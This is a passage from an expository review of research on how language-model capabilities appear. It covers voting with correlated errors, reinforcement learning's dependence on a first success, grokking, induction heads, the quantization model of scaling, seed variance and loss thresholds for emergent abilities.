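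*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts voting (N = 8) with an average correlation of 0.3 between their errors (ρ = 0.3), which count as only 2.6 independent votes. At the same correlation, 1,001 attempts count as 3.3. In the study, giving each attempt a different problem-solving strategy to make the errors less alike did not help.

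The formula describes how much the vote varies, but whether the majority is right depends on how the shared errors are distributed. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, with unlimited votes, the majority is wrong exactly as often as shared circumstances push p, the chance that a single vote is correct, below one half. If p never falls below one half, correlation only increases the number of votes needed.

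For example, suppose a model's average p is 55%, made up of 65% on four fifths of questions and 15% on the rest. With 1,001 votes, the majority is right on about 80% of questions, compared with more than 99.9% if p were 55% on every question. If only three fifths of questions are easier, the average falls to 45% and the majority is right on about 60%. The rise in average p from 45% to 55%, which took independent votes from failure to success, therefore improves the result here by only 20 percentage points.

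Using different models does not necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates and found that 30 answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Some of that correlation could come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make every model appear to err in the same direction.

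### A million steps without a mistake

Voting is most useful on small steps that a model nearly always gets right. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier attempts, one model wrote out the whole solution and went wrong within a few hundred moves.

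The researchers made a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. Each call contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but not the rest of the history. The system kept asking for the same move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a wrong answer has only one form and votes are independent, the chance that the right answer reaches a lead of k first is

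success on one step = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Multiplying this over all the moves gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle.

| Success rate per vote | Whole puzzle solved, with a lead of three votes |
|---|---|
| 98% | 0.01% |
| 99% | 34% |
| 99.5% | 88% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% |

Without voting, even a model that got 99.9% of steps right would have less than one chance in 10^450 of finishing the task. Voting also means that a much smaller improvement in the model can raise its success rate on the whole task from 10% to 90%. The error rate on a voted step is roughly proportional to the cube of the error rate on a single vote, so the single-vote error rate has to fall only 2.8-fold, from about 1.3% to just under 0.5%, instead of 22-fold. The lead an answer needs to win the vote grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the extra computation stays manageable.

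The system solved the puzzle without an error, but shared mistakes were a difficulty. Before the researchers filtered the replies, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than independent errors would produce. GPT-4.1 mini was wrong about once in 1,000 short replies, but about once in ten when a reply ran past roughly 700 tokens, so the researchers discarded long or badly formatted replies instead of trying to repair them. This reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, although one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

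The experiment tested only execution, because the prompt supplied the strategy and the task was already divided into tiny steps. Voting cannot supply an idea that the model almost never generates. A short conventional program can also solve the same puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues say it remains unclear which important problems people or models can divide into such small steps.

### Why reinforcement learning stalls without a first success

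Unlike retries and voting, reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and with it the success rate of each attempt. In a common version for mathematics and programming, the model attempts a problem several times and a program checks each final answer. Training then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The same is true if every attempt succeeds, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) points out.

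The retry formula also shows how much reinforcement learning depends on the model's initial success rate, p. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a problem in each round of training. If p is 0.01%, the chance of at least one success in a round is 0.6%, so the first success would take about 157 rounds on average. If p is 1%, the chance is 47%, or about one round in two. Each success makes further successes more likely, so learning can speed up rapidly once it starts. A modest improvement in the base model could therefore decide whether reinforcement learning on a task makes no progress or works well.

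*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studied this barrier with a small Qwen model. The task was to find a path through a network with ten branches, each ten points long, and the model never succeeded. Ordinary reinforcement learning left its success rate at zero, as did three more elaborate methods. Some of these reward promising intermediate steps, but a step generally counted as promising only if some attempt succeeded from there. All four methods worked on a smaller network that the model could already solve about 20% of the time.

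Adding easier problems worked. When half of the training examples were networks with five branches of five points, the model eventually learned to solve the larger ones too. But the easier problems had to teach the right habit. After training with two-branch networks, the model often explored only two branches before answering, which didn't work on networks with ten.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used partial credit to get past the barrier. The researchers invented a programming language based on a puzzle game, so that no model could have seen solutions to its problems. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each, and training stalled when only complete solutions were rewarded. The researchers then tried rewarding programs for each test case they passed before switching to rewarding only complete solutions. Fewer than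 1% of programs were fully correct for about 450 training steps, and then the success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

The scarcity of successes to learn from helps explain the long plateau. Each training step used 768 attempts, so a success rate of 0.1% would have produced less than one correct program per step on average. Someone who tested the model only before and after training would have seen its success rate go from 0% to 100%.

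The choice of training problems may affect whether progress comes in jumps. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified network that already knows each basic operation and has to learn to combine them. If the problems increase gradually in length, success on each length makes the next one learnable, and progress is steady. Large gaps between lengths lead to long plateaus followed by jumps. Experiments on multiplying numbers of different lengths showed the same contrast.

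### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

These results bear on a dispute that began in April 2025, when Yue, Chen and colleagues published *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

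*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives the results on 500 mathematics problems, using GRPO, a standard training method.

| Attempts allowed | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% |
| 8 | 88.2% | 86.6% |
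| 64 | 94.0% | 91.0% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the original model limits what the trained model can solve. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result, because when the researchers read the original model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems it rarely solved, they found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They also found that the original model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, training on a stronger model's written reasoning extended the range of problems a model could solve.

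Chen and colleagues accept the measurements but dispute the conclusion. They tracked problems that the original model had failed 256 times and found that some became solvable during training. The total number of solvable problems still fell because the model stopped solving a larger number that it had previously solved only rarely. In their view, the losses come from continued training on problems the model can already solve, which narrows the range of solutions it tries. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, the score at 256 attempts rose above the original model's on two harder benchmarks. Their method could learn from these problems because it penalised every wrong answer, instead of comparing each attempt with the group's average.

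Some of the newly solvable problems may have been within the original model's reach, because a problem with a 0.1% success rate has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts. Sun and colleagues' experiment with an invented programming language gives stronger evidence of a new ability, because the model went from no successes to near-perfect scores on a family of unfamiliar problems. But they had to use partial credit to reach those scores, and they found that in easier settings reinforcement learning mainly sharpened existing skills.

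Both effects can also occur in one training run. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes training a trillion-parameter model, with an early phase that widened the range of problems it could solve and a longer second phase that made it more reliable within that range. The effect of reinforcement learning also seems to depend on earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning brought little gain at larger numbers of attempts if the model had already studied worked solutions to the same questions. When reinforcement learning started directly from a pretraining checkpoint, success within 32 attempts improved as well.

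*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides, based on per-step reliability. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. The model solves the problem in 0.004% of attempts and has less than a 1% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises per-step reliability to 90%, the model solves the problem in 12% of attempts and is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that would have counted as beyond the original model on any of these tests.

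Whether the original model sets the limit therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. They restrict their claim to practical numbers, up to about 1,000 attempts per problem, which is far too few to reliably detect a success rate of 0.004%.

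## The case that models learn some skills abruptly

In the accounts so far, steady progress inside a model produces a sharp rise in its success rate. Some researchers argue that part of this internal progress is also abrupt. They think training can form the mechanism for a skill in a short time, and that the skill appears once the mechanism works. That would help explain why the probability of a right answer sometimes rises unusually fast, as it did for addition between the two largest versions of GPT-3.

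Most of the evidence comes from networks small enough to train hundreds of times. Researchers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at many points during training, then work out what the parts of the network compute.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, to fill in arithmetic tables. Each had about 400,000 parameters. One table covered division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, as hours do on a clock. Arbitrary symbols stood for the numbers, so the network had no information about their size or order. The researchers trained it on half of the table and tested it on the other half.

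The network got nearly all of the training entries right within 1,000 steps, where one step is one adjustment of the parameters. It had memorised them, since it could barely fill in the missing entries until about 100,000 steps. Its accuracy on the missing entries then rose, coming close to 100% only after nearly a million steps. The researchers called this delayed success grokking. Anyone who stopped training at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

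The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. When the network was trained on only 25–30% of the entries in a table of rearrangements of five objects, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median training time by 40–50%. Five such cuts would make training take five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, accuracy on the training and test entries rose closer together. Weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks the parameters during training, greatly reduced the amount of data the network needed.

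### What forms before the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Its accuracy on the other sums jumped after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

The network had learned to add by turning round a circle, much as a person adds hours by moving the hand of a clock:

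1. It converts each number a into the angle 2πka/113, where k is a fixed whole number, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines the sines and cosines for a and b, using standard trigonometric identities, to get those for a + b.
3. For each possible answer c, it calculates cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is right.

A single value of k would not separate the answers well. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. This network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the results. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and each answer next to it would score about −2.

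Once they knew the algorithm, the researchers could look for traces of it at earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change fairly smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five waves remain in its output. Excluded loss is its loss on the training sums when the five waves are removed. Removing the waves barely affects the loss of a network that has memorised its answers, but greatly raises the loss of one that relies on the circle.

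| Epochs | What the measures showed | Accuracy on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network was memorising | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the circle method was taking over | Still low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Restricted loss kept falling and the parameters shrank sharply, as weight decay removed the memorised answers | Jumped to nearly 100% |

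The test score therefore jumped after the mechanism had grown gradually for thousands of epochs. This counts against the simplest version of the abrupt-learning account, in which the mechanism itself appears suddenly. But the change was still a difference in kind, because the network replaced about 3,800 memorised answers with one general procedure. That is close to what Krakauer and colleagues require to call a change emergence.

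Nanda and colleagues could not have used their measures to predict the jump, because they had to analyse the finished network first. They also did much of the analysis by hand, for one task. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, researchers usually derive a progress measure from a completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Grokking is still the setting where they have demonstrated this most fully.

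The long delay seems to depend more on the training conditions than on the skill. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables. But learning can be sudden even without the delay. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough data, the gap between training loss and test loss disappeared, yet both still fell sharply partway through training.

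### Induction heads

A clearer case of abrupt learning comes from models trained on ordinary text. Transformers contain attention heads, components that decide, at each token, which earlier tokens to draw information from. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a type of head that continues repeated patterns. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", the latest word is "Mrs" again, and each word is one token. Two heads in different layers then work together:

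1. The first head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Dursley" now carries the information that it followed "Mrs".
2. The second head, called the induction head, searches for a token whose record matches the current word, "Mrs", and finds "Dursley".
3. The induction head raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, even random ones that never appeared together in training, so the model isn't just recalling common phrases. The rule can also make some predictions worse. When induction heads formed, the model became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" up to that point in the passage.

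Induction heads help a model use earlier text to predict later text, which is called in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured this by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 until a model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it was about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss briefly fell faster, which made a visible bump in the loss curve. Such a bump is unusual, since even learning arithmetic would hardly change the average loss.

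The researchers tested whether induction heads caused the improvement. Models with only one layer, which cannot link two heads in this way, showed neither the bump nor much in-context learning. When the researchers changed the design so that a single layer could match on the preceding token, one-layer models also improved, and deeper models improved earlier. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning.

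The evidence for the largest models was only correlational, from about 15 checkpoints each. Another ability, such as passing information between layers, could have formed at the same time and produced part of the gain. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later extended the removal test to bigger models. On invented token sequences, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance without their induction heads. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without them but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

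Even this transition is partly gradual. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examined Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints. The score for induction heads, which measures how strongly they attend to the right earlier token, was 0.019 after 1.07 billion tokens and 0.93 at the next stage examined. Before that jump, the score for the heads that record the preceding token had already reached 0.37, about ten times its starting level, so the first half of the mechanism was well advanced before the second half worked.

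Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested what was missing before a jump. They took neighbouring Pythia checkpoints from just before and just after a model learned a task, such as repeating a sequence or working out who received something in a sentence. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the gain. The earlier model therefore mainly lacked attention to the right parts of the text, and the rest of the network was nearly ready. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, similarly found hidden progress in attention before sudden gains on algorithmic tasks.

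How long these patterns take to form depends on the data. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, in a simplified setting, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the length of the text. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. Zucchet, D'Angelo and Lampinen (2025) found in *The emergence of sparse attention* that repetition in the training data can greatly speed up the process.

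### How abrupt steps add up to a smooth curve

If models learn skills abruptly, their overall loss might be expected to fall in steps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain why it need not. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a model has either learned a given skill or not. Some skills help on far more tokens than others. If k is a skill's rank, from most to least used, the share of tokens that need it is

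p_k = c × k^−(a+1)

Here a is a positive constant, and c makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose also that each token needs exactly one skill, that a model learns the most useful skills first, and that learning a skill lowers the loss on its tokens by a fixed amount d. Once the model has learned n skills, the loss that it could still remove comes from all the others:

remaining loss = d × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

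For large n, an integral gives a good approximation to this sum. The integral of k^−(a+1) from n to infinity is n^−a/a, so

remaining loss ≈ (d × c/a) × n^−a

This is a smooth power law, although the model learned every skill in a single step. The steps soon become too small to see. With a = 1, for example, the 11th skill removes 0.5% of the loss that was removable at the start, and the 101st removes only 0.006%.

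Michaud and colleagues assume that each skill takes up the same number of parameters, so a model with ten times the parameters can hold ten times as many skills. They measured a scaling exponent of 0.083 for Pythia models, which means this tenfold increase lowers the loss by only about 17%. If their theory is right, a modest fall in loss can reflect a very large number of new skills, most of them rarely needed.

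A similar argument applies to data. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the number of skills it learns from D tokens is proportional to D^(1/(a+1)), and the remaining loss is proportional to D^(−a/(a+1)). The Chinchilla law is roughly consistent with this. Its exponent of 0.34 for parameters implies an exponent of 0.25 for data, close to the fitted 0.28. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model usually predicts the exponent for parameters well but underestimates the exponent for training steps.

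Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an invented task that met its assumptions. A network received a string of 100 bits and had to predict whether the number of 1s in three particular positions was odd or even. The task had 500 versions with different positions, some much more common than others. Loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss fell smoothly.

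The results were less clear on real text. Pythia's loss dropped at a single model size on some tokens, but improved at several sizes on most. The researchers suggest that most tokens draw on many skills. They acknowledge that their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in discrete units, and that a smooth process might explain the results more simply. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar distribution of skills from first principles, but its theory suggests that networks learn many of them gradually and in parallel.

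Other researchers have looked for sudden changes hidden in a smooth average. Chang, Tu and Bergen, in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a 124-million-parameter model five times and tracked its loss on a million individual tokens. Loss on single tokens often rose or fell suddenly, although the overall curve was smooth. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split each example's loss according to the direction in which the parameters were moving. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated only the digit positions. Using the split losses also identified the skill of carrying a digit, which GPT-3 had often failed to do.

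### Tasks that need several skills at once

A task can become possible suddenly even if each skill it needs improves gradually. If the skills fail independently, the chance of completing the task is the product of their success rates, as it is for the steps in a long task. The table gives an invented example, a mathematics problem written in Welsh.

| | Understands the Welsh | Sets up the equation | Gets the arithmetic right | Solves the problem |
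|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 40% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Larger model | 80% | 90% | 90% | 65% |

No skill more than doubles, but the success rate on the whole problem rises more than sixfold.

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) reports this effect in a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained on simple artificial pictures. The model's ability to draw combinations of concepts that were not in its training data depended on the product of its skill at each concept, and this ability appeared suddenly. The experiment did not involve a language model.

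In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) argue from scaling laws that models become competent at combinations of skills at nearly the same scale as at the individual skills. This seems to conflict with multiplying the success rates of the individual skills, but the conflict is smaller when the skills are already reliable. If each of three skills fails 1% of the time, the combination fails about 3% of the time, and cutting each skill's error rate to a third lowers that to about 1%. If each skill works only 10% of the time, the combination works 0.1% of the time and seems to be absent.

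A model can find the facts it needs and still fail to combine them. In *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, Steele and Katz (2026) asked models to work out a hidden string, such as a relative's name followed by a birth year, from facts scattered across documents. With three copies of a model working together, Llama 3 8B found 92% of the relevant facts and solved 80% of the problems, while Llama 2 13B found 82% of the facts but solved only 20%. If solving each problem only required finding three facts, multiplying those rates would give expected scores of 78% and 55%, so the weaker model apparently had trouble combining what it found. Each result comes from only 15 problems, so the figures are rough.

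Combining facts without writing out the steps is harder still. To name a singer's mother from the title of a song, a model has to recall the singer and then the mother. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that networks trained on artificial facts of this kind memorise quickly, later learn to answer new questions that resemble the training examples, and only slowly learn to combine facts they had never used in combination. The second recall remains the weak point. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) cites an experiment in which a three-layer transformer went abruptly from guessing to perfect accuracy on such questions.

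*Grokking in the Wild* (2025) moved closer to real language by using questions based on Wikipedia. Grokking appeared once the training data had a high enough ratio of derived facts to basic ones. The researchers had to add data to reach that ratio, so ordinary text may contain too few examples of combining facts for a model to learn this skill easily.

### Why identical models can learn different skills

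Researchers usually train one model of each size, which makes it easy to mistake luck for an effect of scale. A random seed sets the random choices in a training run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from 200 seeds at each of several model sizes. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

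At many sizes, the runs split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. The most common score jumped at a particular size, but the share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually. Still, no run succeeded below a minimum size, and some succeeded as soon as models reached it. The two groups remained when the researchers scored answers by loss, so the scoring rule had not created them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a small model has a 20% chance of learning a skill, a medium one 50% and a large one 80%. A researcher who trains one of each will see a single clean jump 64% of the time, at either the medium or the large model, even though the underlying odds rise steadily. In another 20% of cases, a larger model will lack the skill although a smaller one has it. OpenAI reported one GPT-3 of each size, so the 13-billion-parameter version's 8% on three-digit addition could be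 partly due to luck.

Zhao and colleagues took a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last layers to random values in 80 different ways and trained each copy further on a mix of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They used this method because they did not have the resources to train a large language model from scratch dozens of times.

| Share of exam questions in the training text | Scores of the 80 copies |
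|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0%, because they did not answer in the required form |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All around 25% or more |

A version with 1.5 billion parameters reliably reached the higher group with 10% exam questions. Guessing gives 25%, so the main difference between the groups was whether a copy had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question. The experiment is weaker evidence about how models acquire knowledge or reasoning.

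The Pythia experiments of Baherwani and colleagues used ten complete training runs for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right token typically stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

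Chance matters less for common patterns. Chang and colleagues found that sudden changes on individual tokens were surprisingly consistent across their five runs, and that the results varied least for frequent tokens. Chance may therefore matter most for skills that are rare in the training data or close to the limit of what a model can learn.

### Whether the same thing happens in frontier models

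Most of these networks are far smaller than the models people now use, and researchers chose many of the tasks because those tasks have one clean solution. Grokking in its original form requires many passes over a small dataset, so it is unlikely to be common in pretraining, where developers train a model on most of the text only once or a few times.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. Statistics about the words it wrote changed abruptly when it began to spell real words, but its loss curve showed no break. This suggests that a change in behaviour can fail to show up in the loss. It is not evidence of a sudden change inside the network, and part of the abruptness may come from the scoring, because a word is correct only if all its letters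 are.

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tested whether patterns from small algorithmic tasks carry over to Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. It tracked roughly how many independent directions a model's internal representations used. In both settings this number collapsed early in training and then partly recovered. In the largest model, the collapse came about 49,000 steps before the model could do one hard task. But the collapse also occurred on seven easier benchmarks, where it gave no advance sign of improvement, so it is weak evidence of a mechanism forming. The 410-million-parameter model reached 28% on the hard task and later fell to 4%, which suggests that a model can lose a skill it barely has the capacity for.

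Induction heads form in ordinary language models of many sizes, so they are the best evidence that abrupt learning is not confined to toy tasks. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked them in three models with about a billion parameters and found that they did not form in the same transition as another common pattern, attention to the first token. Even a model's early development therefore seems to involve several separate changes.

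However, induction heads form too early to explain why one generation of models can do what the last could not. In large models they appear 1–2% of the way through training, so both generations have them. A skill that separates a model from its successor would have to form after the older model stopped training, or need more capacity than the older model had. The quantization model allows for such skills, since in it models learn the rarest skills last, but none of these experiments observed one in a frontier model.

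Hu and colleagues' tiny models occasionally succeeded, which also limits how widely the account applies. If a skill were absent until its mechanism formed, these models would have had almost no successes. Abrupt learning is more plausible for a skill that depends on one missing part, such as an attention pattern, than for a task on which many partial methods sometimes work.

Developers could test this by giving closely spaced checkpoints of a frontier model the same hard tasks, with enough attempts to detect success rates far below 1%. A sudden rise from a rate too low to measure would support abrupt learning, while a steady rise through very low rates would support gradual improvement. To find out whether the timing was luck, they would need a second training run from a different seed, which would cost about as much as the first.

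## Does loss decide which tasks a model can do?

If lower loss is what makes new tasks achievable, two models with the same loss should be able to do the same tasks, even if one is much larger or trained for much longer. The other accounts allow their abilities to differ, since one model may have had more reinforcement learning or learned a skill by luck that the other missed. Researchers have tested this by comparing models that have the same loss but differ in other ways. Models that differ only in size and length of training have nearly the same abilities, but differences in training data or post-training can lead to very different abilities.

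### Models of different sizes with the same loss

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) studied six of Meta's OPT models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All six used the same tokenizer and were trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Saved checkpoints let the researchers compare a large model early in its training with a small one that reached the same perplexity later.

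"Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales" tested checkpoints of differently sized models on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, with two solved examples before each question. When average accuracy was plotted against perplexity on held-out text, the curves for the different sizes largely overlapped. They separated when accuracy was plotted against training compute or the amount of training text. Smaller models usually did better at equal compute, because they had trained on more text, while larger models did better at equal amounts of text.

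Six of the tasks showed sudden gains when the researchers compared only the finished models. Accuracy on these tasks rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8, which is a loss of 2.08. But when they followed each model through its training, accuracy rose fairly smoothly, though results for single tasks were noisy. So at least some of the suddenness came from having no measurements between one finished model and the next. The GPT-3 results on addition have the same problem.

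Xia and colleagues also found that models with the same perplexity had made progress on largely the same tokens, whatever their size. They concluded that all the models learn the same things in the same order, and that larger models learn more of them. If so, a model's perplexity indicates how much of that sequence it has learned. The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues has the same implication. If every model learns skills in order of usefulness, its remaining loss determines how many skills it has learned, and therefore which ones. But the order depends on how often each skill is useful in the training data, so models trained on different data may learn skills in different orders.

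Even on the same data, models with equal perplexity differed. The researchers generated passages to which the smallest model assigned a higher probability than larger models did. These passages were grammatical but odd, such as one that began "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great". All the models got better at predicting such text early in training. The larger models later learned to give it a low probability, but the smallest did not.

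The tests were all multiple-choice, and an average over 74 tasks can hide large differences on individual tasks. The overlap is therefore good evidence that loss predicts general ability within a family of models, but weaker evidence that loss determines success on a particular task.

### Four tests that stay at chance until loss reaches 2.2

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked at separate tests, including some with written answers, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and network design. They trained three of them, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. The other 28 had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and trained on at most 500 billion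 tokens.

When the researchers plotted scores against loss, models of different sizes fell on nearly the same curve on each of the 12 tests. Scores on eight tests, which covered general knowledge, common sense, reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to, improved steadily from the start. Scores on the other four stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

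| Test | Task | Score from guessing | Did smoother scores show the same threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in English | 25% | Yes |
| C-Eval | Multiple-choice exams in Chinese | 25% | Yes |
| GSM8K | Mathematics word problems in English | About 0% | Not tested |
| GSM8K-Chinese | The same problems in Chinese | About 0% | Not tested |

None of the 28 smaller models scored clearly above chance on these four tests, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens began to improve once its loss was low enough. Someone who had trained only the 28 smaller models might have wrongly concluded that 1.5 billion parameters were too few for the tasks.

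The model size needed to reach a given loss threshold therefore depends on the amount of training data. To illustrate with the Chinchilla law, suppose an ability appears at a loss of 2.2 on the text DeepMind used to fit the law.

| Training tokens | Parameters needed for a loss of 2.2 |
|---|---|
| 100 billion | 8.9 billion |
| 300 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 1 trillion | 1.2 billion |

The ability would seem to need about 9 billion parameters in one set of experiments and about 1 billion in another. Du and colleagues mention that Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA could beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because Meta used more training tokens and filtered its data better. They propose redefining an emergent ability as one that only models with lower loss have.

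The scoring rule is unlikely to explain the threshold on the two exams. The researchers rescored them using the average probability of the right option, which also stayed flat until loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve before that point. For a question with four options, it adds up the squared errors on all four probabilities, so a model that gives every option 25% gets 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. No model scored below 0.75 before the threshold, and the early improvement came only from models becoming less confident in their wrong answers.

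The two sets of mathematics problems are less convincing. A model has to work through several steps and gets credit only for the correct final answer, so the product rule would keep scores flat at first even if the model were improving at every step. Scores on all four tests climbed gradually after the threshold, so the results show where improvement begins, but not that a small fall in loss takes a task from unachievable to straightforward.

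Similar thresholds appear in smaller experiments. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) trained networks of several sizes on an artificial recall task. One ability appeared at a loss of about 0.065 and another at just over 0.1. These values were nearly the same for every network size, except for the smallest network in one test. Larger networks needed fewer training examples to reach these losses. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's models reasoned better without written steps as loss fell, and that some changes to network design also helped.

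### How practice on similar tasks moves a threshold

Du and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, but in practice training text varies between developers. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) examines one such difference. Developers increasingly pretrain on material that resembles the tasks on popular tests, which gives some models practice that others have not had. This is different from training on the test questions themselves, which would be cheating.

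To compare the models fairly, the researchers gave each one the same extra training on relevant examples before testing it. Most of the apparent cases of emergence then disappeared, including some that the choice of scoring rule could not explain. Many of the weaker models had apparently scored at chance because they had too little training on the task, and a modest amount more raised their scores above chance.

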